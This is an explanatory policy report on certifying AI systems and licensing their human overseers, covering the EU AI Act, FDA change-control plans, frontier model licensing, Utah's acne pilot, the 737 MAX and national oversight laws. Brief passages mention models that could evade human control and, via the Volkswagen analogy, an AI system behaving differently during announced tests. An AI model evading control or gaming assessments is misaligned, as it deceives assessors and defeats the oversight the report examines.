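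The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment for "high-risk" systems. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the current rules. High-risk systems include AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, and AI for a list of sensitive uses, including recruitment, exams, credit scoring, policing and border control. A provider can decide that its system poses no significant risk even if its use is on the list, as long as it documents its reasons before selling the system.

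Providers assess most of the listed systems themselves. A company that wants to sell a tool for ranking job applicants would go through these steps:

1. It checks that its procedures for design, testing and record-keeping meet the Act's requirements for quality management.
2. It compares the tool's technical documentation with the requirements on matters such as risk, data, accuracy and human oversight.
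3. It checks that the way it developed the tool, and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale, match the documentation.
4. A named person signs a declaration that the tool complies, for which the company takes sole responsibility.
5. The company enters the tool in an EU database.

Nobody outside the company has to examine the tool before it goes on sale. American carmakers certify their own cars too, but bad brakes eventually cause crashes that investigators can trace. An applicant whom the tool wrongly ranks last will probably never find out, so mistakes in the company's assessment are less likely to be discovered.

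Outside assessment is sometimes compulsory for biometric systems, such as face recognition. It is carried out by notified bodies, which are organisations approved by a national authority. A provider that fully applies official European standards can either assess itself or use a notified body. It must use a notified body if it applies the standards only in part, or if neither standards nor substitute specifications from the European Commission exist. Delays in writing the standards therefore make outside assessment more likely for face recognition, but not for the job-ranking tool. For systems that police or immigration authorities will use, a public authority takes the place of the notified body. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other listed uses, but it must consider whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work.

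AI in a regulated product goes through the procedure for that product. EU law on medical devices generally requires a notified body to assess software that helps doctors make a diagnosis, so the tool that looks for bleeding in head scans would need this assessment. A medical device that sorts emergency patients could belong to both groups, in which case the product procedure applies under the amended Act.

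None of this is compulsory yet. The rules for the listed uses were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products to 2 August 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law, attributes the postponement to late standards and delays in setting up the national authorities and assessment system.

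Listed systems that are on the market before December 2027 will be exempt from the requirements unless their providers substantially modify them, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This grandfathering, which some of the midwifery laws also included, rewards companies for selling before the deadline and for describing later changes as minor.

### What a notified body examines

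The assessment relies heavily on the technical documentation, which must describe the system's purpose and version, its design and training data, and its accuracy for the groups of people the deployer will use it on. The documentation must include test reports signed and dated by the responsible people. It must also assess the measures that will let people oversee the system, so the case for certifying the system depends partly on a prediction about its operators.

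A notified body reviews this documentation and the provider's quality management. It can inspect the training and test data and ask for more tests, and it must run its own if the provider's tests are unsatisfactory. It can get access to the trained model only if this is necessary and all other reasonable ways of checking have failed. This protects trade secrets, but the body may miss problems that only examining the model would reveal.

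If the training data fails to meet the requirements, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. A certificate lasts up to five years for AI in products and four for the listed uses. During that time, the notified body audits the provider and can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment, even if the system stays with its existing customer. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider described in the original documentation don't count as substantial. A provider with a certificate from a notified body must report any change that could affect compliance to that body, which decides whether the change requires a full reassessment. A provider that assessed its own system also decides whether a change is substantial.

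### Clearance of medical devices in the United States

The FDA had authorised more than 1,600 AI-based medical devices by September 2026 (Mesko, 2026, *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*). Radiology has the most. Most devices went through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can take the "de novo" route instead. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, for which the manufacturer must present evidence that the device itself is safe and effective.

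Clearing a device because it is equivalent to an older one saves effort, since later tools for finding bleeds raise few questions that the first did not. But a small difference from the older device may matter a great deal, as it did with the Therac-25.

Manufacturers normally need a new FDA submission to change a device significantly. Since AI developers often want to retrain their software, the FDA lets them submit a "predetermined change control plan" with the original application. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The manufacturer can then make each change the plan covers without applying again (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Such plans are available under all three routes (McDermott+,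 *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*). The FDA first issued final guidance on them in December 2024, and the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025.

| | EU self-assessment | EU notified body | US 510(k) clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The provider | An approved outside organisation | The FDA |
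| Standard to meet | The Act's requirements | The Act's requirements | Equivalence to a device already on sale |
| Changes planned in advance | No new assessment for systems that keep learning | The same | No new submission if the plan covers them |
| Other significant changes | The provider judges whether to reassess | The notified body judges | New submission |

A change plan is only as good as the test it sets for each update. Suppose the head-scan tool catches 95% of bleeds, and the plan allows an update that catches at least 93 of 100 bleeds in a test. An update that really catches only 90% of bleeds would still pass about one time in five. With a test of 1,000 bleeds and the same 93% threshold, it would almost never pass. A big advantage of agreeing on the test beforehand is that the manufacturer can't choose an easier one after seeing how the update performs.

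### Proposals to license frontier models

Unlike medical devices, which have a stated purpose, frontier models (the most capable general models) can do thousands of different things. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) addressed models that could evade human control or help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Its proposals included safety standards, reporting duties and, for the riskiest activities, a government licence. Some contributors worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and so helped to design a licence that would have applied to their own employers.

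Anderljung and colleagues distinguish between a licence to deploy a model widely and a licence to develop it. To get a deployment licence, a company would have to show that the model met safety standards, much as a drug company does before selling a drug. But thieves can steal a model before its release, and the company may already be using it internally. A development licence could therefore require good security and a risk assessment before training begins. Anderljung and colleagues compare this to the special certificate that experimental aircraft need in the United States, because testing a dangerous machine is dangerous too.

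*Certified Safe* (2024) turned the idea into a procedure, based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs:

1. A company that plans to train a model with more than a set amount of computation applies for permission. It describes the model, the timetable, the capabilities it expects and its security measures.
2. The regulator monitors the training. Meanwhile it writes a list of requirements for releasing the model, and the company plans an experiment to test each one.
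3. After training, the company runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator specifies the conditions for lawful release and the safety measures that must continue afterwards.

The second step is the hardest, because aircraft engineers know much more about what makes a plane crash than AI researchers do about what makes a model dangerous. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that somebody would have to write a complete list of requirements and find reliable experiments to test them. It also points out that a company could skip approval by using a model only internally, and that the amount of computation may be a poor guide to danger.

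Congress had adopted neither scheme by September 2026, when senators were still negotiating over a power to block unsafe models. President Biden's 2023 executive order introduced reporting requirements for the largest models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Later that year, California passed a law requiring large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, though they don't need permission to release a model. The EU also requires documentation and risk assessment for the most capable models, but not a licence. China has come closer to licensing deployment, since many public chatbots there must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch.

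In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues themselves thought that licensing existing models might be excessive. Models have become far more capable since then, so this reason for waiting is weaker. Their other worries still apply. A licence could entrench the largest companies, which can most easily afford to comply, and a regulator without enough expertise might rely on the companies it is supposed to check.

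### Licensing clinical AI as if it were a clinician

Eric Bressman and three co-authors proposed a different kind of AI licence in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in November 2025, one that would treat a generative AI product like a newly qualified doctor or nurse practitioner. According to a summary by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, they argue that the FDA's framework suits narrow tools from a single manufacturer, whereas a generative AI product may combine one company's model with another's fine-tuning and a third's plug-ins.

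The AI would first take the equivalent of national board examinations, with a test for each claimed competence. It would then do a "residency", a supervised pilot at accredited health systems. Its scope of practice would specify which functions it could perform, for which patients and with how much autonomy. Each hospital would decide which of those functions to allow, and could switch the system off if its results fell below a set level. The developer would retest the system every year with updated tests.

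Discipline would also work much as it does for doctors. A board could investigate complaints, put an AI on probation, demand a patch or revoke its licence, and a public database would record these actions. The supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable for higher-risk functions under a restricted licence, while the developer would be liable for lower-risk functions in which the AI has more autonomy.

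The residency and the local approval are the best parts of this plan, because they test the system in real hospitals. The comparison with doctors is weaker for examinations. A medical student who can explain how to treat a stroke can usually recognise one in a patient, since she learned both in the same training. A model may do well on written questions and still make mistakes on real cases that a student would not make. Discipline would also work differently, because suspending one doctor affects her own patients, while suspending a widely used model would remove it from every hospital, including those where it worked well. A board might hesitate to suspend it, particularly if hospitals had already reduced their staff.

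The FDA has since taken up similar ideas. In August 2026 it asked for comments on a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). According to Digital Health Insights, the paper suggests a kind of "board exam" covering clinical knowledge, analysis, safety behaviour, communication and the ability to generalise. It also considers supervised pilots, repeated evaluation and a defined scope of practice. According to Wilson Sonsini's *FDA Introduces a Potential Review Architecture for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the tests would be paired with some confirmation of the device's clinical performance.

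The FDA is also asking whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards (Crowell & Moring, *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, 2026). Patients would benefit from good devices sooner, but more of them would be exposed to harm from bad ones if the monitoring is slow. Lenz (2026) stresses in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA's paper asks 26 questions and is not even draft guidance. The paper has drawn more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, so it is hard to predict how much of the plan will survive.

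### Utah's acne pilot

Utah is already running something close to a medical residency for AI. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a state-approved pilot in which its AI issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, Becker's Hospital Review reported that month. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, which is in effect a narrow scope of practice. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterward up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

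The reviews can reveal common faults but not rare ones. If the AI makes a harmful choice for one patient in 200, the chance of finding no harmful choices is 61% after 100 reviews and 8% after 500. If it makes one for one patient in 2,000, the chance of finding none after 500 reviews is 78%. These figures optimistically assume that the physician notices every harmful choice.

The weekly sample adds evidence slowly. If the physician checked 20 prescriptions a week, a fault affecting one patient in 200 would turn up about once every ten weeks. That is probably acceptable for acne creams, because a bad choice will usually cause nothing worse than a rash. It would be far too slow for blood thinners, where one wrong prescription can kill. A state extending the scheme should therefore base the number of reviews on how much harm a mistake could do, as well as on the AI's record so far.

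### Where the system leaves its tested conditions

A certificate covers a system's intended purpose, so it is much less informative when people can use the system for almost anything. An employer might ask a general chatbot to rank job applicants even though its developer never tested it for that. Under the AI Act, the employer can become subject to the provider's legal duties but is unlikely to have the training data or expertise to carry them out. Testing is difficult even for a known task, because a chatbot may give different answers to the same question, and a spelling mistake in the question can also change the answer.

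Local conditions can make a certificate misleading even when a tool's purpose stays the same. For example, the head-scan tool might catch 96% of large bleeds and 90% of small ones before an update, and 98% and 70% afterward. In a test where only one bleed in ten is small, it would catch about 95% of all bleeds both before and after, so the update would appear harmless.

| Share of bleeds that are small | Caught before the update | Caught after the update |
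|---|---|---|
| 10%, as in the test | 95% | 95% |
| 40%, as in one hospital | 94% | 87% |

The hospital in the second row would miss about twice as many bleeds as before, even though the tool had passed its test. The AI Act requires data that reflects the setting where people will use the system, and providers that train and test on such data are presumed to comply with that requirement. This is sensible, but a provider with hundreds of customers can't test for the patients of each one, so the hospital would have to measure the tool on its own scans, and again after each update.

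Tests also become less useful over time. *Certified Safe* reports that a leading model from before 2020 scored 32% on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing gets 25%. By 2024 the best models had reached 90%, about the same as human experts answering questions in their own fields. Once most models score around 90%, a regulator can't learn much from the test about which is safer. The questions may also have been in a model's training data, in which case a high score could reflect memory rather than ability. Bressman's plan for yearly tests would help only if someone kept writing new questions and kept them secret.

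Some tests measure the wrong thing. In 1937 an American company tested a new liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody tested whether it was poisonous. The medicine killed more than 100 people. The law that followed required evidence of safety before a new drug could go on sale.

A product can also behave differently during a test. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and made the engine look cleaner than it was on the road. Regulators in the United States exposed this in 2015, after the cars had been on sale for years. An assessor who relies only on announced tests under standard conditions would have the same difficulty detecting such behaviour in an AI system, so checks on ordinary use are worthwhile even when test results are excellent.

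### The Boeing 737 MAX

A machine's certification can also depend on an assumption about the people operating it. Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated the plane was climbing too steeply. The software relied on one sensor at a time. False readings caused it to push the nose down repeatedly on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and on another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

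Boeing had expected pilots to recognise this kind of fault and correct it quickly. In a 2019 report on the assumptions behind the safety assessment, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had simulated the unwanted nose-down movement, but not the sensor failure that could cause it. A real sensor failure also set off several other alarms, so the crews had to diagnose the fault while dealing with warnings that the test pilots never saw.

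The assumed response time was about four seconds. A committee of the House of Representatives reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA. The crews who died were licensed, but a licence could not make up for information that Boeing had withheld. The manual for their aircraft did not explain MCAS.

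*Certified Safe* defends using the FAA as a model by citing American commercial aviation's record of only two deaths from 2010 to 2024. That count excludes the 346 people killed in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes because the flights were abroad, although the FAA had certified the design. When the FAA let the plane fly again in November 2020, it required simulator training for pilots and software that compared readings from two sensors. The original approval was based on a misjgudment of how the plane and its pilots would work together, so regulators had to change the requirements for both.

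An assessor could make a similar mistake with the head-scan tool by assuming that a radiologist will catch its errors. It would be better to give radiologists a normal workload that includes scans the tool got wrong, and count how many of the errors they correct. If they catch only half, the assessor should evaluate the tool on that basis, however good the radiologists are at reading scans without it.

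### The competence of certifiers

All of these procedures need people who know how to assess AI, but it isn't yet clear what skills they should have. For *Going pro?*, a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people who work on AI auditing, evaluation, standards or training. The interviewees agreed that assessors need technical knowledge, an understanding of the law and experience with risk management, but disagreed about how much of each. A team of specialists may do better than one person who knows a little about everything.

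Standards could make up for some differences between assessors, but the interviewees had doubts about the existing ones. They commonly complained that ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, often covers whether a company has a procedure but not how good the procedure is. A company could comply by doing very little or a great deal. New York City requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools, which compare how often the tools select people from different groups. A tool that chose applicants at random could do well in this audit, although it would be useless for finding good employees.

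Several organisations already train and certify AI auditors, including BABL AI, ForHumanity and the International Association of Privacy Professionals. Their certificates are credentials rather than licences. Nearly all the interviewees thought some form of accreditation or certification would be useful, but many suggested that their own organisation was best placed to provide it. Partly because of this conflict of interest, which is common when a profession sets its own entry standard, most wanted a government or national accreditation body to be involved. Clients also have trouble judging the certificates, because some indicate real ability and others only look good.

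The certificates may also go out of date quickly. One interviewee thought that evaluating AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, was 80% different from evaluating earlier generative models. An auditor who qualified a few years ago might therefore know little about the systems that clients now want assessed. Someone with a general certificate may also feel qualified to approve a banking or medical system without understanding the field. Groves and colleagues recommend separate tracks for different specialisms, much like the distinction between a general crane certificate and an evaluation on a particular crane. Separate tracks would cost more, however, and could leave small fields with too few auditors.

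Experienced auditors have little reason to get a certificate if clients already trust them. If mostly newcomers apply, clients may start to see the certificate as a sign of inexperience. A test that measured the work directly would be more useful to both groups of auditors. An accreditation body could give AI auditors systems with known faults and record how many they found, much as hospitals audited their technician checkers. It would have to keep changing the faults, or auditors would learn to look only for the ones in the test.

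## What the law now requires of people who supervise AI

An auditor can test an AI system before anyone uses it, but many AI laws also depend on a person supervising it during use. Most of these laws require the supervisor to be competent and let her employer decide whether she is. When a law requires a licence, it is usually one that existed before AI, such as a therapist's or driver's licence.

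### How three articles of the EU AI Act fit together

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to build it so that people can oversee it, and Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign suitable people to do so. Article 4 concerns general knowledge of AI among the staff of both organisations, whether or not the system is high-risk.

The provider of the head-scan tool would have to give the overseer a way to understand the tool's limits, notice odd behaviour, interpret the scores, override them and stop the tool safely. Under Article 14, as the European Commission sets it out, the provider can build safeguards into the tool, specify measures for the hospital to carry out, or do both. For example, it might hide the score until the radiologist has looked at the scan, and tell the hospital to review every low score within an hour. The measures must be in proportion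 to the tool's risks, its autonomy and the setting.

The hospital must then choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the necessary support. Authority matters because a radiologist who spots a mistake can't do much if only her manager may overrule the tool. Article 26 does not define "support", though the term could reasonably include enough time for each scan. The hospital must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the tool and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the hospital has reason to think the tool has become dangerous, it must stop using the tool and tell the provider and the authorities, according to the European Commission's copy of the article.

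Article 14 is stricter for face recognition and other remote biometric identification. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. However, EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. The waiver could remove much of the rule's value, because a false match is especially serious in those settings, where it can lead to an arrest.

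None of the three articles requires an examination, a licence or a minimum number of training hours. A radiologist needs a medical licence under national law, but that licence does not show that she will notice when software has misread a scan. A company with a job-ranking tool could appoint a personnel manager as overseer after one afternoon of training, and no outsider would assess her before she started. The authorities might later decide that she was not competent, but they would probably check only after a complaint or an accident. Unlike the American crane rules, Article 26(2) does not require the employer to record who evaluated the overseer or which system she was evaluated on.

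Articles 14 and 26, like the other high-risk rules, apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products, including the head-scan tool. The maximum fine for breaking either is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms.

The exemption for systems already on the market also covers the organisations that use them, because the European Parliament and Council's amending law applies it to "operators", a term that includes deployers. A private hospital with a tool that went on sale before August 2028 might therefore never have to appoint an overseer under the Act, even though its patients would face the same risks as those in a hospital that bought its tool a month later.

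A company can't escape the rules by putting a person in charge of the final decision, because human involvement does not change whether a system is high-risk, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's account of the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026. Under EU law, then, a competent overseer is an addition to a compliant system and cannot replace one. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reports that the Commission plans further guidelines on what the high-risk duties involve. Those would be a good place to explain what "competence" means.

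### AI literacy after the July 2026 amendment

Article 4 has applied since February 2025. It originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Under the amended text, they must take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" but do not have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". In *Rewriting the rules of AI*, Fazlioglu describes the requirement as softened and says the change took effect on 27 July 2026.

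The preamble to the amendment argues that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened small firms in particular. This is a fair point about a bakery that uses a chatbot to write advertisements, though the old duty already required little of such a business. It called only for best efforts and took account of people's existing knowledge and the setting in which they used AI.

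The amendment matters more for enforcement. Inspectors could previously ask whether employees knew enough, although the law never defined how much that was. Now a firm can point to a course it offered, even if its employees learned nothing from it. Article 26(2) is still stricter, since it requires people who oversee high-risk systems to actually be competent. The new Article 4 therefore mainly affects the much larger group of people who use AI at work without officially overseeing anything.

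Article 4 has no EU-wide maximum fine, so each country decides the penalty for breaking it. However, the Commission's AI Office supervises some systems directly, such as those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. For these systems, it can fine companies for breaking any applicable provision, up to the same limits as for Articles 14 and 26, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until they correct the problem. It would be hard to prove that a company had failed to "support" literacy unless it had done almost nothing.

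The amendment also requires the Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together national representatives, to recommend common objectives. These examples and objectives could eventually lead to a shared idea of what users should know, but not to a test of that knowledge.

### The unfinished standard on human oversight

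Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details of Article 14. A provider that follows an official European standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By 21 October 2026 they had published only one official standard for the Act, on quality management, according to an update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

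The standard on human oversight is still a draft. DIN, the German standards institute, published it for comment on 7 August 2026 as part 3 of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and comments closed on 7 October. The draft distinguishes between reviewing results afterwards, intervening when an alert sounds, and monitoring continuously. Its clauses cover how quickly an overseer needs to react, overload, and cases where nobody could intervene in time. Another clause covers testing for automation bias, which goes further than Article 14's requirement to help overseers stay aware of it, because people who are aware of the bias can still approve a wrong score.

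The draft includes competence requirements for people who review matches from remote biometric identification. For other systems, the provider may end up setting the requirements. *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), from the German association of electrical engineers (VDE), explains that under the planned standard, the instructions for use would state what competence the deployer's overseers need. Because the hospital has to follow those instructions, the maker of the head-scan tool would set the competence requirements for the hospital's overseers.

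Letting the provider set the requirements for supervisors has some advantages, since it knows the tool's weaknesses better than the hospital does. But the provider has mixed motives. A demanding requirement makes the tool harder to sell, because hospitals would need scarcer staff, but it also makes the hospital easier to blame after an accident. A provider might therefore ask for "an experienced radiologist", which sounds strict but excludes almost nobody.

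Spain's AI supervisory agency has published an interim guide, AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025), for organisations that need advice before the standard is ready. European standards bodies are also drafting a competence standard for AI ethicists. iTeh Standards' *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2025) gives July 2027 as the planned publication date, so Europe will probably describe a qualified AI ethicist before it describes a qualified AI overseer.

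### Illinois and AI therapy

Some American states reserve certain work for people who already hold a licence. Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, bans anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can investigate violations and, after a hearing, impose penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

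A therapist may still use AI for some tasks, as long as she takes full responsibility for the results.

| Task | What Illinois allows |
|---|---|
| Scheduling, billing and routine messages | AI may do it |
| Keeping records and therapy notes | AI may do it, but the client must consent in writing if it involves recording or transcribing a session |
| Writing a treatment plan | AI may draft it, but the therapist must review and approve it |
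| Talking with clients as part of therapy | Banned |
| Making independent therapeutic decisions | Banned |
| Detecting emotions or mental states | Banned |

This is a scope of practice for AI, much like the one for pharmacy technicians. It has the same weakness, because a therapist can approve a plan without reading it carefully. Her licence requires training in therapy but not in how language models make mistakes. The Act's definition of a licensed professional also leaves out physicians, so the limits on using AI apply to psychiatric nurses but not to psychiatrists, although the risks to patients are similar.

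Unlike Utah with its acne pilot, Illinois gives an AI system no way to earn permission, however well it performs in trials. This approach is safer if AI therapists turn out to be harmful, and it is easy to enforce against a company that advertises one. If AI therapists turn out to be good, though, it leaves more people without help, because many can't afford a human therapist or face a long wait for one.

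The ban may also miss many of the ways people use chatbots for emotional support. The Act exempts peer support, religious counselling and self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. Its definition of therapeutic communication covers only clinical or professional settings. Someone who talks to a general chatbot about her depression every night may get no protection, even if she relies on it as heavily as she would on a therapist.

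### Licensed clinicians and insurance decisions

Other states use clinical licences to control decisions by health insurers. Since January 2025, California has barred insurers from letting AI refuse, delay or reduce treatment on the grounds that it is not medically necessary. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, must make that decision. The state's managed care and insurance departments enforce the law against insurers and can fine them.

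Software may still approve treatment, which is sensible because a wrong approval mainly costs money, whereas a wrong refusal can leave a sick person untreated. But the law is weak if the clinician barely looks at the case. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of an automated system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. If the figure is right, the licensed doctors who were formally responsible for these refusals could not have read the patients' files.

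Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review each refusal individually and use independent medical judgment, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. This is better than asking for a signature, but it would be easier to enforce if insurers also had to record how long each review took. Similarly, Texas doctors may use AI for diagnosis if they stay within the scope of their licence and review the records the AI creates. Violators face civil penalties.

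### Authorising the car and licensing the company in Britain

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* treats the human differently from the way the EU's AI Act does. The transport secretary can authorise a car as self-driving only if satisfied that it can travel safely, legally and "autonomously" in at least some places and conditions. The Act defines "autonomously" as travelling without anybody monitoring the car or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A car that is safe only while somebody watches it cannot be authorised, so the Wayve cars in London, which have attentive drivers, are not yet self-driving in this sense.

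This largely avoids the problem of automation bias, because the law does not rely on anyone's attention while the car is driving. Safety depends more on the assessment of the car. The government must base that assessment on safety principles that aim for cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". It cannot authorise any car until Parliament has approved the principles, and it published a draft of them for consultation in June 2026 (UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026)).

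A company, known as the authorised self-driving entity, must take responsibility for keeping each authorised car up to standard. The company must be of good repute, financially sound and competent. The transport secretary can vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation if the company breaks a requirement, the car no longer passes the test or the car commits a single traffic offence.

Some authorised cars will still need a person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge. She needs an ordinary driving licence, has to stay awake and sober, and may have to take over when the car signals. Until then she need not watch the road, and the law protects her from prosecution for the way the car drives. The UK government's December 2025 *Call for Evidence Developing AV Regulatory Framework* points to an international rule for automated lane-keeping that gives drivers at least 10 seconds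 to respond. If she does nothing, the car must still deal with the situation safely. The government has asked, but not yet decided, whether she should need special training and how often she should repeat it.

A ten-second warning may be enough for a driver who is looking out of the window but too short for one absorbed in a film, so the requirement that the car cope without the driver is probably more important than the length of the warning.

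The licensed operator is the company that oversees a vehicle with no responsible person inside. It must detect and respond to problems such as a breakdown or a passenger in distress. Using a vehicle with neither a driver nor licensed oversight is an offence. The Act also allows companies to be fined, makes it an offence to give false safety information or withhold it, and in some cases makes senior managers personally liable.

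The government divides the company's remote staff into remote drivers, who steer and brake, and remote assistants, who might identify an object or suggest a route while the car keeps final responsibility for the driving. Remote drivers will need at least a driving licence for the vehicle. The government has asked what training, health checks and vetting to require for assistants, and how many vehicles one person should be allowed to support.

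The number of vehicles per assistant matters because calls for help can coincide. Suppose each car needs two minutes of help every two hours. An assistant with 30 cars would be busy for half of each hour, so about half of the calls would arrive while she was already helping another car. With 10 cars, about one in six would. These figures assume the calls come at random, but cars running the same software can all get stuck for the same reason. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many of Waymo's robotaxis stopped at dead traffic lights, and the company said a spike in requests for confirmation had delayed its responses. A supervision ratio based on an average day would provide too few assistants for an event like that.

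Most of this system does not exist yet. The Act's sections on operator licensing did not come into force when it passed, and they only give ministers the power to create a scheme. According to TransportXtra's *Self driving technology framework consultation launched*, the government planned a further consultation for the second half of 2026 and hopes to have the regulations in place from the second half of 2027.

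### Remote supervisors in Germany and California

Germany regulates the individual supervisor much more closely. Its 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a "technical supervisor" for each driverless vehicle, a person who can switch off the system remotely and approve manoeuvres the vehicle suggests. The detailed regulation, as first issued in 2022, required this person to have an engineering degree or a technician's qualification in a relevant field, as well as training from the manufacturer and a driving licence. The vehicle's keeper must make sure that someone suitable does the job, and can face fines.

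Of the laws here, this comes closest to an entry requirement written specifically for people who supervise AI. The requirement is expensive, however, and an engineering degree does not obviously help someone decide whether a car may drive around a parked lorry. The manufacturer's training is probably more relevant, as with the hospital programmes for technician checkers in pharmacies.

California's 2018 rules for testing driverless cars were less demanding. Remote operators had to hold the right class of driving licence and complete the manufacturer's training programme. The state's motor vehicle department could suspend or revoke the manufacturer's testing permit, so the penalty fell on the employer rather than the operator.

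### South Korea and Vietnam

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires businesses that supply "high-impact" AI to have people manage and supervise it, but does not specify any qualification for them. The science ministry can investigate, order a business to correct a violation, and fine it up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000) if it ignores the order. The ministry has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. For a large company, the order is likely to matter more than the fine.

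Vietnam's AI law, which took effect in March 2026, requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can supervise and intervene. Deployers must preserve that ability while the systems are in use. The law does not require supervisors to hold a licence. Violators can face administrative or criminal penalties and may have to pay compensation.

| Law | Who has to meet the requirement | Who checks, and when | Penalty |
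|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Provider | Provider or notified body before sale, authorities later | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(2) | Deployer, when choosing overseers | Deployer before use, authorities later | Same as Article 14 |
| EU AI Act, Article 4 | Provider and deployer | Authorities, after the event | Varies by country, with EU fines for some companies |
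| Illinois therapy law | Therapist, and anyone offering therapy | State licensing department, before practice and after complaints | Up to $10,000 per violation |
| California insurance law | Insurer and its clinicians | Licensing boards before practice, state departments later | Fines on the insurer |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Self-driving entity and licensed operator | Government, before use and during it | Fines, or loss of authorisation or licence |
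| German autonomous driving law | Vehicle's keeper and technical supervisor | Keeper before use, authorities later | Fines |
| South Korean AI Basic Act | Business supplying high-impact AI | Science ministry, after the event | Up to 30 million won for ignoring an order |
| Vietnamese AI law | Provider and deployer | Provider or certification body before use, authorities later | Administrative or criminal penalties |

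## Proposals to license AI users, supervisors and engineers

Current AI laws leave competence to the employer. Several proposals would instead require a licence, but they disagree about who should hold it. The "AI Driver's Licence", proposed on an online discussion forum, would license ordinary users. *Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI* (NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur, 2023) proposes a new profession whose members would approve AI systems and explain their decisions. *Setting a Higher Bar* (Sharma, 2023) would license the engineers who build AI. An essay in TIME recommends qualifying users much as the American military does.

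| Proposal | Who needs it | What they must show | Who issues it | How authorities enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Driver's Licence | Users of "advanced" AI systems | A pass in an exam after 5–12 hours of study | Independent organisations | AI companies check their users, and governments audit the companies |
| "AI Architect" | The person who signs off an AI system | Qualifications set by a regulatory body | The regulatory body | Discipline, the courts and negligence claims |
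| Licensed AI engineer | People who build AI | Academic requirements, and perhaps an exam and experience | A licensing body of AI engineers | Discipline and malpractice claims |
| Military-style qualification | Users of risky systems, and their organisations | Training and vetting for a particular task | Governments or professional bodies | Limits on access, and an identifier for each user |

### A driver's licence for AI users

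Under the AI Driver's Licence, an international body such as the International Organization for Standardization would decide what users need to know. Independent organisations would teach and examine users online. Anyone who passed could use every advanced AI system, probably for life. Companies offering these systems would have to check that each customer had a licence, and companies and customers would both face penalties for breaking the rules. One model for the exam is an online course in research ethics that scientists must pass before they can access patients' data in a database run by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

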